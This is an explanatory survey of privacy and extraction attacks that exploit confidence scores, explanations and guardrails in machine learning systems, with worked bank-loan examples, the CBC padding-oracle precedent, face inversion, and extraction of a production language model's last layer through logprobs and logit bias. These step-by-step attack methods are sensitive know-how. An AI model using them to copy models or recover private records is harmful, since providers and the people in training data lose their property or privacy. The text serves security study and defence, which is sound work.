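# Explanations, confidence scores and guardrails as targets of attack in machine learning systems

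## Background: the parts around a model and what attackers want from them

A machine learning model is a function, fitted to past examples, that turns a new input into a prediction. Organisations usually deploy it with other parts that explain its predictions, attach confidence scores to them, or block some requests and answers. Developers add these parts to earn trust, keep people safe or protect private data. But each part also returns information to the user or reacts to the user's input, which makes it a possible target of attack.

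Suppose a bank scores loan applications online. An applicant enters an income, existing debts and a few other facts. A bare model would return only a decision, in this case to decline. The bank's service also returns the probability that the applicant would repay (0.62, where the bank requires at least 0.70) and a reason (the debts are too high). For some applications it returns no decision, only a notice that a loan officer will look at the case or that the service has blocked the request.

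The difference between a model and the system that contains it matters for security. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes a standalone model as a function y = f(x) that its developer trains directly on a dataset and that users query one input at a time. A system includes the whole pipeline of data collection, training and deployment, with filters that clean the training data, code that prepares inputs or alters outputs, and filters that reject queries. These components can make the treatment of one person's input depend on another person's, whereas a standalone model handles each input independently. The paper argues that most methods for protecting privacy assume a standalone model.

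An auxiliary mechanism is any part of a deployed system that explains, qualifies or restricts the model's predictions. The security perimeter is the set of components, inputs and outputs that a security analysis covers. If an analysis covers only the bank's model f, the probability, the reason and the refusal are outside the perimeter.

### Explainers, confidence estimates and guardrails

An explanation is an output that gives the reasons for a prediction. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), write it as e(x) = φ(f, x; R), where φ is the explainer, f the model, x the input and R anything else the explainer uses, such as reference records, training examples or the model's internal gradients. If the bank's explainer compares each applicant with a sample of earlier borrowers, that sample is part of R, and those borrowers' data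 affect the explanation.

Several types of explanation recur in the literature on attacks. A gradient gives, for each feature, how fast the score changes when that feature, such as income or debt, changes by a tiny amount. For images, the same calculation produces a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the decision. LIME, a widely used explainer, queries the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple local model to the outputs. The weights of that simple model are the explanation.

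A Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP explainers compute, is a feature's average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which the features can be added. Suppose the bank's model gives 0.80 for an applicant about whom it has no facts, 0.76 with the income alone, 0.68 with the debts alone and 0.62 with both. The income then contributes −0.04 if it comes first and −0.06 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.05. The Shapley value of the debts is −0.13, and the two values add up to −0.18, the change from 0.80 to 0.62.

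A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. For a rejected loan applicant, it could be the same application with debts of 9,000 euros instead of 12,000, which the model would have approved. Lenders might offer such explanations because applicants can act on them. Each one also reveals a point on the other side of the model's decision boundary.

An explainer gives reasons for a prediction, while a confidence score is the model's estimate of how likely the prediction is to be right, here 0.62 for the outcome "repays". Scores are well calibrated if they match observed accuracy, so that about 62 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.62 repay. Abstention means declining to predict, or passing the case to a human, because confidence is too low. The bank might send every application with a score between 0.68 and 0.72 to a loan officer.

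A guardrail is a rule or classifier outside or around the model that blocks, changes or reroutes requests or outputs. At the bank, it could be a filter that locks out a client who submits hundreds of nearly identical applications. An abstention and a block may look much alike to the user, but an abstention results from the model's low confidence, while a guardrail can block a request that the model would have answered with high confidence.

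### What an attacker may want

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers' aims into privacy compromise, integrity violation and availability breakdown. Privacy compromise includes the most kinds of attack. One is model extraction, in which a competitor of the bank might copy its model by sending in applications and training a lookalike on the replies. This leaks the bank's property rather than anyone's personal data, so "privacy" is a slightly odd word for it. Oksuz and colleagues still include extraction in their survey of privacy attacks, partly because a stolen copy can help with attacks on people.

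Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, depending on what the data were. For example, if a bank trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on their payments, anyone who learns that a customer's record was in the data also learns that the customer had fallen behind.

Model inversion goes further and reconstructs a private record, or a hidden attribute of it, from what the system returns. The victim does not have to be in the training set. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, another survey, that inversion often targets the data people submit while using a model. The attacker could use a forwarded or stolen letter in which a bank explains a decision to someone else. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways to obtain an explanation, of which this is one.

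An integrity violation distorts the output. An outsider might manipulate inputs to make the confidence score too high or too low. The operator can also distort the output. For example, a bank that discriminates has a motive to show its auditor innocent-looking explanations. An attack on availability stops the service for other people, for instance by making the bank's fraud filter block honest applicants. Vassilev and colleagues observe that technical protections against misuse have created another attack surface, since an adversary can try to circumvent or disrupt them.

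An attacker's access is usually called "black-box" (can send queries but cannot see the model's parameters) or "white-box" (knows the parameters). Oksuz and colleagues argue that "black-box" is too broad, because it covers both a service that answers yes or no and one that returns a full gradient with every reply. An attacker learns far more from the gradient.

### A precedent in cryptography

Cryptography offers an earlier example of an add-on undermining a sound system. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, Eurocrypt 2002) considers a cipher that encrypts messages in blocks of eight bytes. The sender pads the last block with one byte of value 1, or two bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the padding and typically sends an error message if the padding is malformed. The presence or absence of this error conveys one bit of information, which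 was not intended to disclose anything about the text.

Vaudenay studied cipher block chaining, a mode of encryption in which the receiver runs each block through the inverse cipher and then combines the result with the preceding ciphertext block by the bitwise operation "exclusive or". The attacker puts a made-up block in front of an intercepted one, submits the pair and varies the last byte of the made-up block until the error disappears. The decrypted text then most likely ends in 1. The attacker combines that 1 with the byte he put in, again by exclusive-or, to get the byte that the inverse cipher produced, and combines this with the last byte of the genuine preceding block to get the last byte of the original text. He then moves one byte to the left and aims for a padding of two 2s. Each byte takes 128 attempts on average, and a whole block takes 1,024. The attack recovers the text without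 revealing the key or breaking the cipher.

A variant of Vaudenay's attack also worked against a mode of encryption that its designers had proved secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, and it even recovered part of the secret key. The proof was correct, but its model of the attacker did not include error replies.

How much damage this did in practice depended on how each system handled a padding error. In TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, the error ended the session, so an attacker lost the connection after a wrong guess. The version for mobile phones sent its warnings unencrypted and usually kept the session open. In *Cryptography in the Web*, Duong and Rizzo later found the same one-bit reply in ASP.NET, a Microsoft framework used by a quarter of all websites, according to a 2010 estimate. One component returned web error code 500 if the padding was invalid and 404 otherwise.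 They used that difference to build attacks that decrypt secrets, forge ciphertexts and download the file in which applications keep their keys.

Removing the reply was surprisingly hard. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher had used a different error message to attack RSA encryption in SSL, the forerunner of TLS. The designers kept the vulnerable modes and added countermeasures, then more complicated ones. Nineteen years later Böck, Somorovsky and Young, in *The ROBOT Attack*, reported vulnerable hosts on 27 of the 100 top-ranked web domains, and they signed a test message with Facebook's private key to demonstrate the attack. They exploited timeouts and connection resets as well as error messages. They recommended dropping RSA encryption from TLS altogether.

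Debenedetti and colleagues also draw the parallel to machine learning. They borrow the term side channel for information that leaks through how a system is built or run, beyond what its main output should convey, and distinguish four kinds by the component involved. The parallel has a limit. Honest users lose little without padding errors, and a designer can make the errors harmless, as Vaudenay proposed, by checking that a message is authentic before looking at its padding. A bank cannot treat its reasons for refusing an applicant that way, because the information they give about the model is what the applicant asked for.

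### Measuring what leaks

An attacker's success rate can be very misleading. Suppose the bank trained its model on 10,000 borrowers from a city of a million adults, and an attacker wants to identify them. One test flags 60% of the borrowers and 10% of everybody else, so its accuracy is 75% on a sample with equal numbers of both. Across the city, it flags 6,000 borrowers and 99,000 other people, so fewer than 6% of those flagged are borrowers from the training data. A stricter test flags only 5% of the borrowers and 0.1% of everybody else. Its accuracy on the even sample is about 52%, barely better than guessing, but across the city it flags 500 borrowers and 990 other people, so about a third of those flagged are borrowers from the training data.

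A test's true-positive rate is the share of members it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. They illustrated this with a simple attack that labels a record as a member when the model's error on it, its loss, is small. Against an image classifier, the attack reached 60% accuracy and was good at recognising non-members. But among the 1% of records with the smallest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members.

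Their likelihood ratio attack trains many models with and without the record in question and checks which group the target model's loss on that record fits better. It found ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Reporting results at these rates has since become usual, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), which also warns that the standard procedure often requires training too many models to be practical. The test sample must also be large, because with 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single false positive.

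Attacks can only show that a system leaks. Differential privacy offers a bound in the other direction. A randomised procedure M satisfies it, with budget ε and failure probability δ, if for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, one person's presence in the training data can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would otherwise be, plus δ. This bound also covers the set of results on which an attacker would answer "member", so it limits membership inference. For a given record, the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that limit is about 0.27% plus δ. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, and the limit rules out almost nothing at that false-positive rate. Developers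 usually achieve the guarantee by limiting each record's influence on the model during training and adding random noise.

Ferry and colleagues note that the differential privacy guarantee survives any further computation on the result, provided that the computation does not depend on the data. An explainer that works only from a differentially private model therefore inherits the protection, but one that takes its reference sample from the raw training records does not. The bound then covers the model but not the explainer, much as the proof about encryption did not cover the error reply, so the service as a whole may exceed the bound.

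What remains is to separate the add-on's share of a leak from the rest. Oksuz and colleagues define it as a difference, which may go by the name of marginal leakage:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

Here M is a measure of success (not the randomised procedure above), A the attack, o the prediction, e the explanation, K the attacker's prior knowledge and Q the query budget. Suppose a rival with 500 queries builds a copy that agrees with the bank's model on 88% of new applicants when the service returns decisions and probabilities, and on 95% when it also returns counterfactuals. The counterfactuals then raise agreement by seven percentage points. The same comparison works for a filter or a confidence score, with that output replacing e.

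K and Q must stay fixed, but Oksuz and colleagues find that many studies changed the optimiser, the query strategy or the architecture along with the explanation, so their gains cannot be attributed to the explanation alone. Q must also be counted carefully, because one request for a LIME explanation can trigger many evaluations of the model inside the service. A Δ near zero does not show that a service is safe, because the rival may already have been able to copy the model from the probabilities alone.

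## Confidence scores that reveal the model

A model computes its confidence scores from its weights, so an attacker can work out the weights of a simple model from a handful of scores.

Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

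Here x is the list of d features, w the list of their weights and b the constant. Undoing the squeeze gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Anyone who receives p can compute the left side, the log-odds. The right side is linear in the d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 queries determine them, provided the resulting equations are linearly independent.

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debts, both in units of 10,000 euros. A rival sends three made-up applications:

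| Income, debts | Probability | Log-odds | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6059 | 0.43 | b = 0.43 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7171 | 0.93 | weight of income = 0.93 − 0.43 = 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3165 | −0.77 | weight of debts = −0.77 − 0.43 = −1.20 |

The rival can now score any applicant. An applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and debts of 12,000 has log-odds of 0.43 + 3 × 0.50 − 1.2 × 1.20 = 0.49, which is a probability of 0.62, the same as the bank's figure. The number of loans the bank trained on does not affect the attack.

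The bank could respond by reporting fewer digits. With two decimals the replies become 0.61, 0.72 and 0.32, and the rival gets 0.45, 0.50 and −1.20, which is almost as accurate. With one decimal the replies are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, and the rival gets 0.41, 0.44 and −1.25. This copy makes mistakes, such as declining an applicant with debts of 9,000 euros and the same income. It gives her a probability of 0.65, while the bank's model gives 0.70 and approves her.

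Rounding hides the most information near 0 and 1. With two decimals, a score of 0.50 gives the log-odds to within 0.02, but a score of 0.99 means they could be anywhere from about 4.2 to 5.3. Because the rival chooses the queries, he can still locate exact probabilities. If scores have one decimal, he can raise the income on a made-up application until the score changes from 0.6 to 0.7, which happens at a true probability of 0.65. Each further query halves the remaining uncertainty about the income at which it changes. Rounding therefore makes the rival send more queries, but he can still recover the weights. In the extreme case, the service returns only decisions, and the output changes only at the bank's threshold of 0.70. The rival can then find the line between approved and declined applicants, but not how fast the probability changes on either side of it.

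### Copying models from commercial services

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested model theft on services that sold predictions by the query. Services such as Amazon's and BigML's let customers upload data and train a model, and some let them charge other people to use it. Four of the five services the team compared returned confidence scores. The team attacked only models it had trained itself on public data, so the attacks harmed no one.

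Copying a logistic model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At Google's prices the attack would have cost under ten cents. Models on Amazon's service were a little harder to copy because the service first sorted each numerical feature into ranges and gave each range its own weight. The attackers found the edges of the ranges by changing one feature at a time and watching for jumps in the score. They used 1,485 queries to copy a model that predicts people's income, which took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. The edges also contain information about the training data, because Amazon placed them so that each range held the same number of training records.

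For neural networks the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to fit a copy to the scores by trial and error. Copying a small network with 2,225 unknown weights took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

Decision trees need another method because their scores are not equations in a set of weights. A tree tests the input's features in sequence until it reaches a "leaf", and every input at that leaf gets the same score. Two inputs with the same unusual score have therefore probably reached the same leaf. Tramèr and colleagues changed one feature at a time and tracked the score, which let them rebuild a credit-risk tree on BigML exactly. The tree had 26 leaves, and the attack took 1,150 queries.

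They also ran attacks without any scores, which comes close to measuring how much extra information the scores leak. For yes-or-no logistic models, the most exact method needed about 50 times as many queries as equation-solving, while a method that used fewer queries reached 99% agreement with 827 on average. For models with more than two classes, attacks without scores needed about 100 times as many queries as equation-solving. For small neural networks, they reached 99.16% agreement with 108,200 queries per model. For models of this size, then, scores help an attacker greatly when the number of queries is limited, but much less when the attacker can keep querying.

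Rounding confidence scores protected some models more than others. For multiclass logistic models, scores with four or five decimals were as useful to the attacker as unrounded ones. Two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Classification trees gained more protection, because rounding gives several leaves the same score and the attacker can no longer use it to tell them apart. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of these trees. Regression trees gained no protection, since the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

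Differential privacy does not protect a model's weights from extraction, because it only limits how much any one training record can influence them. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that discards the data and sets every weight to zero. This procedure is perfectly private because no record has any influence, but an attacker can still recover the weights by solving the equations.

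### Recovering faces and survey answers

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used confidence scores to target the people in the training data. They trained face recognition models on photographs of 40 people. Such a model takes an image and returns a score for each name. An attacker who knows a name and wants the face starts from a blank image, works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the score for that name, makes them and repeats.

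To judge the results, the researchers showed crowd workers a reconstructed face and five photographs, and asked them to pick out the person or say that the person was not among them. For the simplest of three models, the workers were right 75% of the time, and when the person was among the photographs, they picked correctly up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have been right a little under 20% of the time. The two models with hidden layers gave blurrier faces. The method finds an image that scores highly for a name, which need not resemble any one training photograph. The method threatens privacy here because each name belongs to a single person, so a typical image for the name is a picture of that person.

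This attack used the model's internals to compute the changes. An outsider who sees only the scores has to estimate the changes by nudging the pixels, which takes about 20,600 queries for one face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues instead extracted the model first and inverted the copy offline. They needed 41,216 queries for all 40 faces, and the pictures looked the same as those from the original model.

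Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding too. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05 their attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. They concluded that a service can avoid such attacks at negligible cost to its usefulness, but they also wrote that they had not tried to adapt the attacks to the defence. Later work gives reason to doubt the conclusion:

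- *Truncated scores.* *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey, describes attackers who train a second network on public images to turn a list of scores back into the image that produced it, even when the list contains only the few highest scores.
- *No scores.* Ye and Zhu (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, reconstruct recognisable records from labels alone. They use the model's error rate to estimate how far records lie from the decision boundary, and generate substitute scores from that distance.

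Rounding confidence scores stopped one algorithm that relied on smooth changes in the score, but the early attacks were limited. *The Secret Revealer* describes the results of previous attempts to invert even simple neural networks as unconvincing, and presents a new method with high success rates on deep networks.

An attacker can also use inversion to try to infer a single private fact. Fredrikson and colleagues tested this on a decision tree published on BigML, based on a survey about how Americans like their steak. The survey also asked whether people had ever cheated on their partner. An attacker who knows a respondent's other answers tries "yes" and "no" for this one and looks at how many respondents in the training data followed each path through the tree. The tree's confidence scores are based on these counts.

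About 57 of the 332 people in the sample had answered yes. With these counts, the attack identified 12 of them, or 21%, and made no false positives. Without the counts, it found equally many, but about one in seven of its "yes" guesses was wrong. A second survey asked 16,127 people about X-rated films. With counts, the attack again made no false positives but found only 0.7% of those who had said yes. Without counts, 61% of its "yes" guesses were wrong. Guessing "no" for everybody would have been more accurate overall than either attack, so here too average accuracy does not show who is at risk.

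*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes a version that needs only the model's replies to queries. The attacker knows the true outcome for a person and queries the model with each of the two possible values of the private attribute. If the model predicts the outcome correctly both times, the attacker guesses the value that gave the higher confidence. If it is wrong both times, the attacker guesses the value that gave the lower confidence.

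### The last layer of a language model

These methods cannot recover all the weights of a large language model, because it has billions of them and its inputs are words, which an attacker cannot change by a small amount. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) instead described an attack on only the last layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reported the same weakness at about the same time.

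A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their total. The logits are computed from the hidden state, a list of h numbers that summarizes the text, where h is the model's hidden width. The last layer uses a table of weights, W, to turn the hidden state into one logit per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. The LLaMA models, for instance, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

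Scores for 32,000 tokens that all come from 4,096 numbers cannot vary freely. Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, whose last layer turns the hidden state (h₁, h₂) into the logits h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Three prompts give:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits of the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| C | (3, −1) | 3, −1, 2, 4 |

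An outsider sees only the last column. B is not a multiple of A, so the scores can move in at least two independent directions. But C is exactly twice A minus B, and every further prompt will also give some combination of A and B. Although each list has four numbers, all possible lists therefore lie on one plane, from which the outsider knows that the width is two.

For a real model, the attacker sends more than h different prompts and counts the independent directions among the replies, which is the rank of the matrix they form. The rank can never exceed h, and in practice it nearly always reaches it. Because computers round their numbers, the extra replies are never exact combinations of the others. The attacker therefore computes singular values, which measure how far the replies spread along each direction, and finds where they drop to the level of rounding noise. For Pythia-1.4B, an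 open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop after 2,047 values. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of the official 768, and inspecting the model showed that it uses only 757 dimensions.

The replies also reveal the last layer. In the toy model, A and B are enough to work out that the third score is always the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. But doubling every number in the hidden state and halving every weight in W would leave the scores unchanged, so no number of queries can distinguish the original model from the altered one. More generally, the attacker can recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

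### What the attack cost and what it recovered

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface gave the logarithms of the probabilities ("logprobs") for the five most likely tokens. However, it also let customers add a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100, to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. The attacker adds a large bias B to a token i, which lifts it into the top five, and compares its logprob yᵢ with that of the model's own favourite token, y_R. Softmax divides both by the same total, which cancels, so the difference between the original logits is

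zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

In the toy model, the most likely token after prompt A is the third, with a logit of 3. A bias of 10 raises the fourth token's logit from 1 to 11. Its logprob is then 8 above the third token's, and subtracting the bias gives −2, the original difference between their logits (1 − 3). With five logprobs visible, each query reveals the relative logits of four tokens. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that one complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. An attacker who only wants the model's width, h, needs only slightly more than h tokens per prompt.

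Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, to keep the other three models' weights secure, and then deleted the data.

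Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of an early 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, without confirmation from OpenAI. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because faulty replies can only raise the measured figure, which is therefore probably too high, and because widths are traditionally powers of two. The second reason is weaker, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has one of 1,600. From 4,096 they guessed that the model has about 7 billion parameters, or more if only part of it works on each token.

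Most of each model stayed hidden. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with a width of 8,192, the last layer holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the earlier computation is not linear, and they expected no immediate practical consequences from the theft of the last one. The attack does not yield a working copy of the model or any of its training data. It matters mainly because outsiders had never before taken exact weights from a deployed language model of this kind, and because it relied on two features that customers used every day.

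Finlayson and colleagues see the leak as useful to customers and argue that providers need not close it. The set of score lists that a model can produce works as its signature, which differs even between successive training checkpoints of the same small model. If the scores change but the signature does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If both change, it has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. A customer could also catch a company that resells another's open model under a new name, unless the company had retrained it slightly. However, auditors need the same access as thieves, and a provider that trusts only auditors has no easy way to tell the two apart.

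### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option that repeated the prompt. That combination had given customers scores for every token of the prompt at once.

One remedy is to forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes the attack about ten times as expensive, but an attacker who sees no scores can still raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it. In the toy model, the fourth token overtakes the third when its bias passes 2, the gap between their logits. The same search for a flip defeats rounding at the bank. The best version of the attack without logprobs needed 3.7 queries per logit, against 0.25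 with them. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on this expense, but pointed out that once somebody maps and publishes a model's signature, everyone else can work out a complete list from about as many logits as the model is wide.

Removing logit bias would stop every attack in the two papers, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete lists without it. But customers use it to steer the model's output, and a plain list of banned tokens would replace only some of those uses. A provider can instead add random numbers to the hidden state and matching columns to W, so that the model looks wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. A provider could also limit the number of biased queries on any one prompt. To stop an attacker with many accounts, it would have to pool the records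 of all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

Complete score lists can also help attackers reconstruct a hidden prompt, as researchers showed in 2023, and the shortcut through a model's signature makes these lists much easier to get. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) still includes model inversion among the ways to recover the examples a company puts in a prompt to teach the model a task. These examples can contain private data, so the scores may expose information about the company's customers as well as its model.

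Whether a service leaks its model's width therefore depends on which scores it returns and which settings customers can adjust. Researchers have studied logit bias most, but Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings could serve the same purpose. One is temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more or less random. If customers can set it freely, a series of queries could reveal the logits even on a service that returns only text.

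## Explanations that reveal the model

A rival who gets only probabilities from the bank needs at least one query for each unknown weight. If the bank also explains each probability with a gradient, the rival can work out all the weights of a simple model from one reply.

In a linear model, f(x) = w·x, raising a feature by one unit always changes the output by that feature's weight, so the gradient at any input is the list of weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts from this case. In logistic regression the gradient is w multiplied by p(1 − p), and the rival knows p. For the bank's applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and debts of 12,000, p is 0.62 and the gradient is (0.118, −0.283). The rival divides the gradient by 0.62 × 0.38 to get the weights, 0.50 and −1.20, and then uses the score to get the constant, 0.43. He needed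 three made-up applications when he had only probabilities, but with the gradient he needs only one application, which could be his own genuine one. For a model with 784 weights, one reply that includes the gradient replaces 784 replies that give only probabilities.

### Finding the hidden units of a neural network

Milli and colleagues extended the attack to neural networks with one hidden layer. Each of the h units in this layer computes a weighted sum of the d inputs. It passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network's output is

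f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0),

where Aᵢ is the list of weights inside unit i and wᵢ the weight of that unit in the output. Each unit is on for some inputs and off for others, and the boundary between the two is flat. Together, the boundaries divide the space of possible inputs into regions. Within a region the same units are on, so the model is linear and its gradient is constant. At a boundary one unit switches, and the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ.

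Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, f(x, y) = max(x + y, 0) + max(2x − y, 0). The attacker moves along the line y = 1 from left to right:

| Position | Units that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| x below −1 | none | (0, 0) |
| x between −1 and 0.5 | first | (1, 1) |
| x above 0.5 | both | (3, 0) |

The gradient first jumps by (1, 1) and then by (2, −1), which are the weights of the two units. To find a jump, the attacker compares the gradients at the two ends of a segment of the line, checks the midpoint, and continues with a half in which the gradient changes. He stops when the segment is short enough that it very probably contains only one boundary. The real attack uses a random line, so two boundaries are unlikely to cross it at almost the same point.

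A jump of (2, −1) could mean that max(2x − y, 0) has switched on or that max(−2x + y, 0) has switched off. To find out which, the attacker gets the model's ordinary output at 2h points and solves a set of linear equations. In the example, one output is enough, because the network returns 0 at (−3, 1) and the other three combinations of units would return 2, 7 or 9.

Each search takes on the order of log h steps, so the whole attack needs on the order of h log h gradient queries, however many inputs the model has. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of dh queries, because the network has dh + h weights and each reply is a single number. The proof requires the units' weight lists to be linearly independent, so the network cannot have more hidden units than inputs. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open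 question.

Gradients reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, but the attacker can eventually recover the same information from outputs. Without explanations, an attacker can estimate a gradient by changing each of the d inputs slightly, and the same attack then takes on the order of dh log h queries. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) also exploited the places where ReLU units switch, using only outputs. In under an hour, and with about three million queries, they extracted a 100,000-parameter network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The copy's output was never off by more than about 0.00000003.

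### How much gradients save in practice

For networks with more layers, Milli and colleagues trained one copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original and another to match only the outputs, then compared their accuracy on new images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network (a common type of image classifier) reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, copying the same type of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy only tenfold.

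The saving looks smaller if we count the numbers returned instead of the queries. Ten gradients for images of 784 pixels contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 replies with a probability for each of ten digits contain 10,000. Gradients may therefore mostly provide the same amount of information in fewer replies. The smaller number of queries still matters to a provider that charges per query or watches for customers who send too many.

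These attackers had real images to send. When Milli and colleagues sent random noise instead, the MNIST copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 queries without gradients. The attacker's choice of architecture also mattered. Gradients still cut the number of queries tenfold when a VGG11 network copied a ResNet-18, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11.

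*MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) studies attackers who have no images. Such an attacker trains a second network to generate queries on which the copy and the original give different outputs, because those queries are the most useful for training the copy. Training this second network requires knowing how the original's output would change with each pixel. A gradient explanation provides this directly, while without explanations the attacker has to estimate it from many extra queries. Oksuz and colleagues report in their survey that on CIFAR-10 the copy reached 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while an earlier method without explanations needed 20 million. With 20 million queries and gradients, it reached 91.61%. The saving is eightfold, but 2.5 million queries is still a lot for an attacker to send unnoticed.

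Services often process gradients before showing them, to make the pictures clearer. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input. For a linear model this hides nothing, because all those gradients are the same. For a neural network it blurs the jumps in the gradient. Even so, Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients in their training experiments, even on CIFAR-10.

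Miura and colleagues also attacked Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Processing the gradients did make a difference here, since SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped the attack on pictures of clothes and house numbers but were less effective on CIFAR-10. The MEGEX attacker relies on the gradient to generate useful images, so distortions in it may hinder him more than an attacker who already has real photographs.

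Explanations can leak more on harder data. Oksuz and colleagues single out an attack called DTMEA for its clean comparison, which runs the same design with and without explanations. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 points on MNIST and 1.53 on the pictures of clothes, but by 9.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. They probably add little on MNIST because a copy of a digit classifier is already accurate without them.

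### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) argues that counterfactuals can reveal a model's internal logic, because an attacker can collect many of them. For a linear model, one may be enough. Some researchers have argued that counterfactuals can explain a decision without revealing this logic, because each one concerns a single case.

Suppose a model's decision boundary is the line 3x + 4y = 10. An attacker submits the point (0, 0) and receives the nearest counterfactual, (1.2, 1.6). The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the attacker knows one point on the boundary and the direction in which the boundary runs. The line must be

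1.2x + 1.6y = 1.2² + 1.6² = 4,

and multiplying by 2.5 gives 3x + 4y = 10. One counterfactual would be enough even with a hundred features.

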